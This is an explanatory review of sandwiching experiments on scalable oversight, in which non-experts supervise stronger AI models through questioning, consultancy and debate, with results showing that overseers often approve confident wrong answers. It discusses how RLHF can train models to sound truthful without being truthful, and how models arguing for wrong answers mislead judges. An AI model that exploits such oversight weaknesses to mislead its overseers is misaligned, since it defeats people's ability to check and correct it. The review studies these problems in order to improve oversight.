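# Sandwiching Experiments and How Oversight Success Changes with the Capability Gap

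## How a sandwiching experiment works

A sandwiching experiment tests whether people can supervise an AI system that is better than they are at a task. The experimenters choose a model that is more capable at the task than the non-experts who supervise it, but less capable than the experts who later check how well the supervision went. The method is part of research on scalable oversight, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) defines as supervision that stays reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance.

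The need for such supervision comes from the way developers train chat assistants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. The raters are the only check on whether an answer is true. Training makes wrong answers rarer when raters catch them, but it reinforces wrong answers that raters mistake for right ones, because these score just as well. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, conclude that raters who cannot tell true outputs from false ones will train a model merely to sound truthful. This can happen without any intent to deceive. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, point out that a system trained on human judgments might have no notion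 of truth apart from the answers people call best.

It is hard to measure how often this happens. To count the wrong answers that an overseer approves, someone has to know which answers are wrong, and no one can know this reliably for a system better than every human expert. But where an expert can check the work, the expert could do the supervising.

Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this problem in a 2021 essay on aligning "narrowly superhuman" models, meaning models that could already outperform a sizeable group of people at a particular task. Such a model is superhuman only relative to that group, so researchers can have people who know less than the model supervise it without help from experts who know more. The experts then grade the result. The non-experts are in roughly the position everyone may be in with later systems, except that here experts can check the result.

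### The three roles and the two loops

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, turned the proposal into a detailed design. The non-experts understand the task and want it done well, but they lack some knowledge or skill they need both to do the task reliably and to judge the model's attempt. The experts have all the required knowledge and skill and judge in good faith, so their evaluation is the best supervision available.

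Bowman and colleagues call a model capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as further training on a moderate number of good examples, would make it perform well. They call it misaligned if it is capable but does poorly when someone simply asks it to do the task. A sandwiching experiment needs a model that is misaligned in this sense. If the model lacked the knowledge, no supervision could draw it out, and the experiment would not measure oversight.

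Cotra's example is medical advice. A large language model such as GPT-3 has learned from far more medical research than any one clinician has read, but also from outdated and debunked research and many uninformed social media posts. The task is for a group of non-clinicians to prompt or train the model to give only appropriate advice, without consulting clinicians or the medical literature. Bowman and colleagues suggest that they might ask each question in many different ways and accept only answers that the model gives consistently and supports with reasonable-sounding evidence. This would catch some errors, but not a popular misconception that the model repeats every time.

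The ban on expert help covers written material as well as live advice, and it lasts until the end of each experimental cycle. Although real overseers would use a library, it would not contain answers to questions beyond the best experts. A non-expert who looks up an answer during the experiment therefore shows only that the answer was already available.

A sandwiching experiment runs in two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts try to get the model to do the task properly, check its behaviour, and try again until they are convinced that it performs well. The experts then review the model's behaviour and compare it with that of a model aligned under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers use the experts' review to revise the oversight technique, then run the inner loop again. At the end of the outer loop, they judge whether any technique of the kind being studied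 is good enough for the task and, if none is, how often it fails and how harmful the failures are likely to be.

Only the inner loop will exist when the overseen system is better than every expert. Bowman and colleagues therefore aim for a technique that lets non-experts succeed on the first attempt, without feedback from the outer loop, across many tasks and with increasingly capable models. If a technique passes after ten rounds of revision, some of its success may come from the experts' verdicts in those rounds.

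### What researchers simplify, and what they lose

The full design is expensive, so most experiments use a looser version. Bowman and colleagues changed the design in two ways for their first experiment, in which people using a chat assistant did better than either the people or the assistant alone.

One of the simplifications Bowman and colleagues made was to hold the model fixed. Participants could talk to it but could not inspect it or train it further, so their goal became getting good answers out of the conversation. This excludes every oversight technique that works by changing the model. Bowman and colleagues argue that a success under these conditions is still nearly as strong as a success in the full design, because the answers that people and model reach together could later serve as training data. That seems right for what the overseer can extract from a given model. But a fixed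 model has had no chance to learn which errors this particular overseer lets through, and that learning is what made oversight a problem in the first place. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also worked with fixed models, and they state in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that their results are only a proxy for how a procedure would fare in training.

The other change replaced the experts with an answer key. Researchers can score a multiple-choice test without paying a specialist, but they lose the comparison with expert supervision, so they cannot say how much better the model could have done under the best overseers. They are also limited to tasks that have an answer key, and much of the work for which people would want trustworthy AI has none. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers "fuzzy" research tasks, which are hard to supervise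 because people's judgment of them is unreliable, and concludes that it is unclear whether existing oversight proposals work on them. Some experiments still use an expert. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a user without much software expertise guides a model as it writes a product requirements document, the specification from which developers build a program. An expert who took no part in the writing then evaluates the document, and the measure of success is how close non-expert supervision comes to expert supervision.

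Artificial sandwiching simplifies the experiment further by replacing the human non-expert with a weaker language model. An experiment that would have needed weeks of recruiting and paid labour then runs in hours. This allowed Kenton and colleagues to cover nine tasks and several judges, with about five million model calls.

An experiment that replaces the human overseer with a weak model loses evidence about people, with their particular biases and limits of attention. Weak models differ from people in ways that can decide the result. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports one such difference. To give the model judge something to correct, the experimenters wrote a prior belief into its instructions and told it to disregard its general knowledge. The experiment may also lose the conflict between the two parties. If the overseer and the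 overseen are a small and a large version of the same assistant, they may differ only in ability, and then the small one does best to accept whatever the large one answers. To make oversight necessary, experimenters usually have to add the conflict themselves, for instance by ordering the stronger model to argue for a wrong answer.

People can also stand in for the AI. Irving and Askell recommended all-human experiments in 2019 because the AI systems of the time could not yet hold the conversations that mattered. Michael and colleagues later recruited members of a university debate team to play the knowledgeable but unreliable system, since skilled human debaters could mislead a judge better than the models available in 2023. The judges' only disadvantage relative to the debaters was that they had not read the story under discussion. An overseer who lacks a document may not resemble one who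 lacks the skill to follow the reasoning, so Kenton and colleagues tested the two situations separately.

### Debate and consultancy

The simplest way to oversee the model is to talk freely with it. Researchers have also designed protocols, which set who speaks, which side each speaker argues, and what the overseer decides at the end. An overseer who only picks an answer is called a judge.

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and the judge chooses between them. In an example from Irving and Askell, the question is where the judge should go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks, and the first has nothing to add. A judge who knew nothing about passport processing can now decide, because each debater had a reason to bring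 up whatever would hurt the other's case. Debate relies on the hypothesis that the most convincing arguments in this game are true and useful or, as Michael and colleagues put it, that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. Irving and Askell suspect, however, that debate amplifies the judge's existing tendencies, so a judge prone to confirmation bias might judge worse after a debate than before it.

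In consultancy, a single AI system argues to the judge for one answer, with no opponent. The experimenters assign it the correct answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with the consultant will be right on only half the questions. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback, with one unreliable expert facing one person who cannot check its claims. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) object in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that a consultant forced to defend an answer it would not have given is artificially weak, so a protocol may beat consultancy without being much good.

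Open consultancy lets the AI system choose which answer to defend. The term comes from Fabien Roger, who in 2024 described a version in which the system is also trained on how convincing the judge finds it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, follow Kenton and colleagues in using the term more broadly, without requiring this training, but agree that Roger's version would be a harder baseline to beat. Open consultancy is closer to ordinary use of an assistant than assigned consultancy is, and it lets a judge do well by trusting the consultant blindly. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the consultant chose the correct answer on 88% of questions about a text that the judge could not see, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of questions involving images.

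### Keeping score

Those three percentages are deference baselines, the accuracy an overseer would get by always accepting the model's answer. Readers need the baseline to interpret a result. A judge who is right 80% of the time has done very well in assigned consultancy, where deference gives 50%, but slightly worse than always deferring in a setting where deference gives 84%.

Studies most often report accuracy, the share of the overseer's decisions that agree with the ground truth. They usually compare it with the overseer's accuracy when working alone, which shows whether the protocol helped. Judging whether the overseer contributed anything also requires a comparison with the model alone. In one experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people answered 55% of difficult two-choice questions correctly by themselves and 71% after questioning a language model, while the model alone scored 75%.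 The assistance raised people's accuracy by 16 percentage points, but they would have scored 4 points higher by accepting the model's answers.

A false approval occurs when the overseer accepts an output that is wrong according to the ground truth. Elasky and colleagues argue that false approvals should be counted separately because of their effect when the overseer's verdicts serve as rewards in training. A false approval then teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a false rejection only withholds a reward from a good answer. Accuracy alone weights the two errors equally, and it overstates the skill of an overseer who favours one verdict when that verdict is usually right.

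Calibration is how well an overseer's confidence matches their accuracy. A well-calibrated overseer who claims to be 90% sure is right nine times in ten. Michael and colleagues measure calibration error by grouping judgments into ten-point bands of stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. Recchia and colleagues use the Brier score, the average squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, for which lower is better. Accuracy can improve while the Brier score worsens. Participants who first read the model's arguments for both answers had a final accuracy of 73%, against 69% for those who did not, but a worse Brier score, at 0.376 against 0.329. The difference in Brier score is probably not due to chance, though the difference in accuracy may be.

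A hypothetical example shows how much the scores can differ. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Each question has two choices, so rejecting the model's answer means choosing the other one. The overseer alone would get 60 right.

| Procedure | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Accuracy | False-approval rate | Gain over overseer alone | Gain over deference |
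|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer alone | 48 | 8 | 60% | 40% | 0 | −20 |
| Always accept | 80 | 20 | 80% | 100% | +20 | 0 |
| Protocol A | 79 | 18 | 81% | 90% | +21 | +1 |
| Protocol B | 62 | 4 | 78% | 20% | +18 | −2 |

Protocol A has the best accuracy in the table and beats both baselines, but it is nearly useless as oversight because it lets through 18 of the 20 errors, more than twice as many as the unaided overseer would. Protocol B is less accurate than blind trust but catches 16 of the 20. If approved answers are rewarded, A rewards 97 answers, of which about 19% are wrong, and B rewards 66, of which 6% are wrong. Elasky and colleagues report a score that would separate the two protocols, called macro-F1. It is the average of two scores, one for the overseer's "correct" verdicts and one for the "incorrect" verdicts, each of which accounts for both misses and false alarms. Protocol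 A gets 0.53 and Protocol B gets 0.72.

A person can also do better than always deferring to the model without being skilled at catching its errors. Recchia and colleagues describe a simple strategy in which a person answers when they happen to know the answer and otherwise defers to the model. This strategy can outscore both the model and the unaided person even if the person never sees through a bad argument, though the advantage shrinks as models come to know everything the person knows. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* focuses on the overseen system instead of the judge. Its agent score difference measures how much more a protocol rewards an AI system for telling the truth than for deceiving, which is closer to what matters if the protocol will be used to train a model.

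The deference baseline also changes with the capability gap. Let *p* be the share of the model's answers that are right, *f* the false-approval rate, and *r* the share of right answers that the overseer wrongly rejects. The overseer's accuracy is then *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*). Deference has accuracy *p*, so the overseer's gain over deference is (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) − *pr*, which is errors caught minus right answers rejected, as shares of all answers. If the model is right 80% of the time, an overseer who catches 80% of errors beats deference as long as they reject fewer than one in five right answers. If the model is right 95% of the time, they must reject fewer than about one in 24. If *f* and *r* stay fixed, with *r* above zero, the overseer will therefore eventually do worse than deference as the model improves, even though the errors they catch may be the ones that matter most.

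## Non-experts questioning a chat assistant

The first sandwiching experiment tested about the simplest oversight technique possible, in which people talked to the model and then decided what to believe. Bowman and colleagues ran it in 2022 with an Anthropic chat assistant that had 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and had been trained on human feedback to be helpful. To show that sandwiching was possible with the models of the day, they needed tasks on which careful people do badly alone but much better with the model's help.

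### Two tests and ten participants

Bowman and colleagues used two existing sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU draws largely on practice exams for high-school, university and professional students, so many of its questions need specialised knowledge, such as what kind of covenant restricts the size of building lots in a land sale. The researchers expected the assistant to have much of this knowledge but to be poor at combining it, so the person could still contribute. QuALITY asks about texts of around 5,000 words, mostly short stories in the published examples. An educated adult can answer its questions after reading the text, which takes 15 to 30 minutes. Participants had five minutes, so they had to use the assistant, which had the full text, to find the relevant passages.

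Surge AI, a data-labelling company, supplied five participants for each test. Each participant answered 100 questions with the assistant and a different 100 without it, and gave a confidence level with every answer. They could reset the conversation to clear the assistant's earlier answers from its memory. This was useful because the assistant tended to stick to its earlier answers, so an early mistake could affect the rest of the conversation.

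In each group, one person working alone scored far higher than the average of the other four (84% against 57% on MMLU, and 89% against 49% on QuALITY). Both also outscored the model's best result, and Bowman and colleagues excluded them because a sandwiching experiment needs overseers who lack something the model can supply. The researchers suspect that one was good at trivia and the other at speed-reading, though they can't fully rule out cheating. They acknowledge that excluding such people makes it harder to observe cases where the assistant fails to help. Both excluded participants also scored higher alone than the remaining participants averaged with the assistant.

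| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone, average | 57% | 49% |
| People alone, pooled vote | 66% | 50% |
| Model, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model, best result | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model, average | 75% | 77% |
| People with the model, pooled vote | 78% | 86% |
| Published estimate for experts | 90% | 93.5% |

The model did best when it reasoned step by step 20 times and then answered based on the reasoning that a model of human preferences rated highest. People with the assistant beat this result by about 10 percentage points on both tests. The pooled vote combines the four participants' answers, giving more weight to the more confident ones.

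This experiment did not measure expert performance. The 90% for MMLU is what the benchmark's creators assumed a committee of experts would score, and the 93.5% for QuALITY comes from people who had no time limit. If both figures are accurate, the pooled votes fell 12 points short of expert supervision on MMLU and 7.5 points short on QuALITY.

Pooling people's votes helps only when they make different mistakes, so the size of the gain can indicate how much their mistakes overlap. On MMLU, pooling added 9 points when people worked alone but only 3 when they had the assistant. The smaller gain is consistent with the assistant leading several people to the same wrong answers, although there was also less room to improve. On QuALITY, pooling helped more with the assistant, adding 9 points compared with 1 point without it.

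### Confident mistakes

Access to the assistant raised people's average confidence from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. Some of this increase was justified because their accuracy also rose, but they became more confident in wrong answers too. The pooled vote reached 99% confidence, the highest the method allowed, on 84 MMLU questions and 89 QuALITY questions. Only 81% of those MMLU answers and 88% of those QuALITY answers were right. These samples are small, but they imply roughly 16 and 11 wrong answers among those an overseer would have been most ready to approve.

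One published conversation shows how this could happen. The question was which leadership style got the most work out of the subjects in a 1939 experiment by Lewin, Lippitt and White. Using a technique that others in the study recommended, the participant asked about the options in separate true-or-false questions, each in a new conversation. The assistant rejected "laissez-faire" and said that democratic leadership had been the most productive. It then rejected "authoritarian", the correct answer, and the participant chose "democratic".

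In one conversation the assistant said that laissez-faire leadership produced the least work, and in the next it said that authoritarian leadership was the least effective. A participant who compared the two statements would have found that at least one was wrong, but not which. The assistant also made the false claim that mattered in both conversations, so comparing them wouldn't have exposed it. Bowman and colleagues say that participants sometimes accepted confident, plausible falsehoods because they knew little about the field and had few ways to check. The researchers conclude that the technique isn't good enough for high-stakes use.

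### Why the answers should have stayed hidden

After each question, the interface showed participants the correct answer. Bowman and colleagues did this so that people could see which of their techniques worked and would try more of them. This is an important departure from the sandwiching design, in which experts review the non-experts' progress only at the end. When no expert can check a system, its overseers have to work out for themselves when a method has become reliable enough to use. In this experiment, participants could use the correct answers to help them judge that.

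The feedback seems to have had little effect on the scores. The questions were too varied for one answer to give away another, and accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% from the first half of the assisted work to the second. Participants also did all their assisted questions first, so any general improvement with practice would have favoured the unassisted condition. The feedback may have had more effect on what participants learned about the assistant. They came to trust its statements of fact and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning, which an overseer without an answer key would have found much harder to learn. Bowman and colleagues planned to let participants in later work practise on a different task from the one being tested.

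### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

Bowman and colleagues credited some of the gain to cross-examination, in which people asked for definitions before asking for an answer, requested explicit reasoning, and tried several approaches to the same question. Recchia and colleagues later obtained the transcripts, along with those from the original team's replication with a stronger model, and examined whether people who questioned the assistant more also did better.

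On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a correct answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. Accuracy was highest when the participant sent no messages. Participants who reset the conversation at least once were also less likely to be right. The difference in message counts was larger in the replication, with an average of 3.6 for correct answers and 5.8 for wrong ones.

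Recchia and colleagues suggest that part of the MMLU gain may come from participants answering the questions they know and deferring to the model on the rest. A small example shows why this strategy's advantage fades as the model improves.

Suppose an overseer faces 100 questions with four options each. They know 40 of the answers and get 15 more by guessing on the other 60, so they score 55 alone. The model scores 60 alone, and its 40 errors are spread evenly, with 16 on questions the overseer knows and 24 on the rest. The overseer now answers the 40 familiar questions and copies the model's answers to the other 60, 36 of which are right. Together they score 76, well above either alone. Now suppose the model improves, and that it first learns the things ordinary people know.

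| Model's score alone | Its errors on questions the overseer knows | Its errors on the other questions | Score together | Gain over the model | Model errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 16 | 24 | 76 | +16 | 16 of 40 |
| 80 | 4 | 16 | 84 | +4 | 4 of 20 |
| 95 | 0 | 5 | 95 | 0 | 0 of 5 |

In the last row, the overseer contributes nothing and approves every error the model makes, so the rise in the joint score is not evidence of better oversight. If the overseer were also wrong about two of the 40 answers they thought they knew, the joint score would be 93 and the model would score higher alone.

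The same arithmetic comes close to the real figures. An overseer who knows 43 answers in 100 and guesses the rest would score 57% alone. With help from a model that is right 57% of the time, whether or not the overseer knows the answer, the two together would score 75.5%. Bowman and colleagues measured 57.2% and 75.4%. The match may well be a coincidence, because the assistant did better than 57% when it reasoned step by step, as participants often asked it to, and it was probably stronger on the questions that people also found easy. But the calculation shows that a gain of this size on MMLU doesn't require anyone to have caught the assistant in an error.

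The transcripts don't prove that this happened, though. People would naturally ask more about harder questions and get more of them wrong, however well they questioned the assistant. A participant who always either knew the answer or deferred at once would also have needed at most one message, but the average was several times that. Recchia and colleagues therefore claim only that the strategy may explain some of the gain.

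Prior knowledge cannot explain the QuALITY results, because participants wouldn't already know the plot of an obscure science-fiction story, and five minutes isn't enough to read it. The transcripts fit this. Right and wrong answers both came after an average of 4.5 messages, and the replication also showed no significant difference in message count. Participants said they instead asked the assistant to quote the passage that contained the answer, then searched the text to check that the quotation was real. When the assistant only paraphrased, they searched for a distinctive word from the paraphrase, such as "Jupiter" or "radium gun". In one published conversation, a participant asked whether the hero ever gets mugged. The assistant said yes but then described a space battle, and the participant still chose the right answer.

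This looks much more like oversight than the MMLU result does. The participants had a source they trusted and could use the assistant's claims to decide where in it to look, so checking an answer took far less time than finding it. The technique would also work with stronger models wherever those conditions hold. It is less useful for questions whose answers aren't written anywhere the overseer can search, and participants found the assistant less reliable on questions of interpretation, such as a story's message.

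### When people cannot fall back on their own knowledge

To find out what people could do without prior knowledge, Recchia and colleagues ran a new experiment with questions that few participants could answer alone. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Each of the 192 participants got four two-option questions and could question OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked. The instructions taught them the techniques that had seemed to work in 2022. The researchers chose each person's four questions so that the model had answered exactly three correctly when asked directly.

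As the previous section reported, assisted people scored 71% overall and the model alone scored 75%. People did much worse on the questions where oversight was needed. Each participant saw one question that the model had got wrong, and people ended up with the right answer in 72 of these 192 cases (38%), below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Even 38% overstates how often participants recognized that the model was wrong. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations behind that figure. In 20 of them, the model happened to give the right answer, because its responses vary between attempts. Another 12 involved luck, apparent slips, a participant who already knew the answer or one who broke the rules. In the remaining 40, about one in five of all 192 cases, the participant got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from what it said. Recchia and colleagues doubt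 that looking for contradictions would work against a model that was consistently wrong or skillfully deceptive.

The half of the participants who first read the model's arguments for both options were not reliably more accurate overall, but they did significantly better than the other half on questions the model got wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so the result is tentative and needs follow-up. It does give some support to debate as an oversight method.

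The participants had spent about seven minutes on each question and could consult only the model. Either might explain their poor results, so the second experiment changed both. This time, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions in much the same fields over several weeks. For each question, they saw an answer written by GPT-4, knowing that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then had about 20 minutes to research the question online without using other AI systems. Half of them also received six research questions, written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer. For a Lojban translation, for example, one suggestion was to look up the exact meanings of the two verbs that distinguished the options.

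People with this guidance scored 73% and people without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so both groups scored slightly lower than they would have by accepting every answer. If everyone spent the 20 minutes, the participants did around 1,700 hours of research in total.

### Confirmation bias

Participants in the second experiment stated their confidence three times: before they saw GPT-4's answer, just after they read it, and again after their research. On average, research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less in those cases than when GPT-4 was right, so they could somewhat distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

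Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports one's existing beliefs. Participants' own accounts fit this explanation. Many treated a failure to find anything against GPT-4's answer as evidence for it. One, who had not understood the legal question well enough to settle it, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Another checked whether the research questions led to results that agreed with GPT-4, found that they did, and wrongly concluded that the answer was right. A wrong answer to a technical question usually contains many true statements, and someone who looks those up will be reassured.

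Recchia and colleagues also found that the guidance was poor. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggested research questions would have helped a non-expert towards the right answer, and 55% of those it had marked as high priority. Participants who followed the guidance conscientiously would have spent much of their time on details that weren't in dispute.

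A separate group of ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment, so the right answers were within reach. Two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for firm conclusions, and they weren't part of the randomised comparison. Still, if unaided research gets 73%, GPT-4 gets 75%, and their mistakes are at least partly different, then someone who weighed the two well should beat both. The participants who could do their own research and see GPT-4's answer didn't do so. Seeing the answer first seems to have replaced some of their own judgment instead of adding to it.

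Bonuses for correct answers may have helped a little. In a first wave of 67 participants, those with guidance did significantly worse than those without, at 72% against 74%. This disadvantage disappeared in the second wave, where 39 participants earned $15 for each correct answer and had clearer permission to keep researching. But the second wave was smaller, so a difference of that size was also less likely to show up. Confidence in wrong answers rose in both waves.

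Recchia and colleagues think these null results provide little evidence about how promising scalable oversight is in general. They tested two simple aids on questions with two options, and did not test stronger protocols such as debate over several turns. Better research guidance might have worked, as might using overseers with some expertise, who would have found checking easier. They planned the second experiment to detect an improvement of about four questions in 48, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. They ask that future studies compare a protocol with simple deference and test it on overseers who already know, or can guess, the model's answer. An evaluator who has to decide whether a highly capable system is trustworthy will probably start out inclined to trust it.

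### The same pattern with newer models

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models, and their errors may have been easier or harder to spot than those of current models. Two larger studies from 2026 used newer assistants, and both separated the questions the model got right from those it got wrong.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 420 people with GPT-5-mini on exam questions, fact-finding, long texts and the detection of deception. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so choosing perfectly between their answers could add at most 8.9 points to the model's accuracy. The study tested several rules for choosing, including one that used the person's answer only when the person was confident and the model wasn't. That rule is close to an automated version of answering what one knows and deferring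 on the rest. Combining the answers in these ways raised accuracy from 68.9% for the model alone to 69.3%. The tasks differ from those of 2022, so the two results don't form a trend line, but a gain of 0.4 points is what one would expect from the last rows of the table above.

Xu and colleagues also selected the 191 questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from people agreeing with the model more often when it was right. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on those questions, compared with a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on the questions the model got wrong.

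Another method split each question into parts and had people answer the parts the model was unsure about. It raised accuracy by 25 points on a small set of QuALITY questions but did not raise it on three tests of spotting deception. Xu and colleagues think splitting up a conversation draws attention to its topic, when the overseer needs to notice whether the AI is being deceptive.

The largest of these studies found that help from a model could make people worse at correcting its mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including unsafe plans by AI agents and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. They chose tasks on which models still make many mistakes. Without help, groups of three people were nearly as accurate as the model, at 62.5% against 65.3%. When people saw three candidate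 answers from Claude Sonnet, in random order and with reasons for each, their overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7%. But on the items that Sonnet got wrong when working alone, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. A second method, in which Google's Gemini divided up the task and filled in the parts where its confidence was high, raised overall accuracy to 64.5% but lowered accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong from 36.2% to 21.8%.

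In both cases people gained on items that the model got right and lost on items that it got wrong, and these changes nearly cancelled out in the average. On one set of detailed plans for AI agents, people working alone missed about 10% of the unsafe plans, compared with 19% and 15% with the two kinds of assistance. Shi and colleagues caution that they compared conditions and did not establish that the assistance caused the differences. Still, the direction matches what Recchia and colleagues saw with much older models, and here it appears in judgments that real safety work depends on.

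Showing people alternatives was supposed to prevent this. On a set of questions about lying by AI systems, the model's first choice was sometimes wrong while another of its candidates was right. Among people who picked one of the candidates in those cases, only 11% picked the right one, even though nothing on the screen showed which answer was the model's first choice. They may have been swayed by the explanations, which the model could presumably make more convincing for its first choice.

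### Specifying software

In all of these experiments, someone already knew the right answers. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* applies sandwiching to a more open-ended task, in which a non-expert guides a model in writing a software requirements document. The user starts with a request like "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform", and the model can fail by writing a professional document for a different website from the one the user had in mind.

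The proposed technique replaces free conversation with a structured interview. The model divides the project into a tree of small decisions and, for each one in turn, asks the user to choose between options or rank them. Users can also say they don't care or don't know. After each decision, the model records the preference and revises the remaining questions. Users therefore never have to write a specification or judge a long document as a whole.

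Nearly all the users were simulated. In the main experiment, DeepSeek-R1, a language model, played the non-expert in 37 cases, and its instructions contained the requirements the simulated user was supposed to have. The experimenters chose it partly because GPT-5 and Claude didn't stay in the role of someone who doesn't know or doesn't care. On a test set of 272 exchanges, its replies matched those of human annotators 67.7% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 72.2% of the time. Another language model played the expert and scored each document by the share of checklist items it satisfied.

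| Model writing the document | No conversation | Free conversation | Structured interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.55 |

The headline improvement of 54% compares the interview with free conversation for Gemini. Free conversation had made Gemini's documents worse than no conversation at all, and the interview's improvement over no conversation is 19%. Measured against no conversation, the improvement is about 4% for Claude and 39% for GPT-5, which shows the clearest benefit.

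The experimenters also trained a smaller model to conduct the interviews, rewarding it for getting fewer "don't care" replies from the simulated user. This raised its average score only from 0.527 to 0.536. Adding rewards based on the expert checklist raised the score to 0.559, but overseers would have no such checklist for a system whose work experts can't check.

The only human participant was a hired non-expert who worked with GPT-5 on ten cases. The scores rose as the interviews went on, but the study did not compare them with the same person's results using free conversation. In a published extract from a session about a tool for monitoring website speed, the model asked three questions and marked a recommended option for each. The user accepted the first two recommendations and made their own choice only on the third. The finished document included neither the programming interface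 nor the command-line tool that the target requirements called for.

The study gives reasonable evidence that well-chosen questions can draw out wishes a user would not have thought to mention, but weaker evidence about oversight. The simulated users had the right requirements in their instructions and only needed to be asked, whereas a real non-expert may have no view on half of the decisions. The model also had no incentive to give a misleading recommendation. The design calls for a comparison with expert supervision, but the study reports no score for a document produced with an expert as the user, so the remaining gap between non-expert and expert supervision is unknown.

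## People judging debates between stronger debaters

People who question a single model have to find its errors themselves, whereas in a debate an opponent looks for them. The first experiments with human judges found no benefit from debate. Later experiments found a benefit, after researchers changed both what the judges could see and the baseline for comparison.

### Short arguments under time pressure

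For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for answers to questions about stories from QuALITY, the reading test that Bowman and colleagues also used. Writers had at most 500 characters to argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, and picked one to three short extracts from the story as support. They earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and a larger one if that answer was wrong.

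The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds to answer each two-option question. They could see the whole story and lacked only the time to read it. They had just the story in one condition, the story and the extracts in another, and the story, the extracts and both arguments in the last. Three workers judged each question in each condition, for about 13,000 judgments on the released questions alone.

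The extracts improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not. Accuracy was 63% to 70% with the story alone, 72% to 74% with the extracts, and 68% to 72% with the extracts and arguments, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong option. Of the 91 workers who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or had given up on them after being misled.

These writers had not rebutted each other's arguments. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a round of rebuttals. They also kept only the top 16 of an initial 32 judges, and gave them five minutes per judgment and the option to abstain. With the story and extracts, judges were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time. When they also had the arguments and rebuttals, they were right 72.2% of the time and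 wrong 20.7%. The difference was not statistically significant, and it nearly vanished when the payments gave judges more reason to abstain. Poor writing doesn't seem to explain the result, because the researchers rated the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average.

Sixteen judges are too few to rule out a small benefit. But these judges could also skim the story instead of listening to the debaters, and Michael and colleagues suspect that they learned more from skimming.

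### Hiding the text

Judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues saw only the debaters' arguments and the excerpts the debaters chose to quote from the story. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so a debater could not pass off an invented one. Each turn allowed 750 characters of text, including up to 250 of quotation. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate, so a debater who lied always risked the opponent getting another turn.

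Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges, including 12 undergraduates from the debate team and six members of the research team. In 91% of debates, judges began nearly undecided, with 45% to 55% confidence in each answer. They ended up right in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies, in which one person defended a randomly assigned answer. If the two protocols were equally good, a gap this large would appear by chance about 4% of the time. With so few sessions, the true gap could be anywhere from roughly zero to 20 points. The consultancies also differed from the debates in that they began about four months later and involved a somewhat different set of people.

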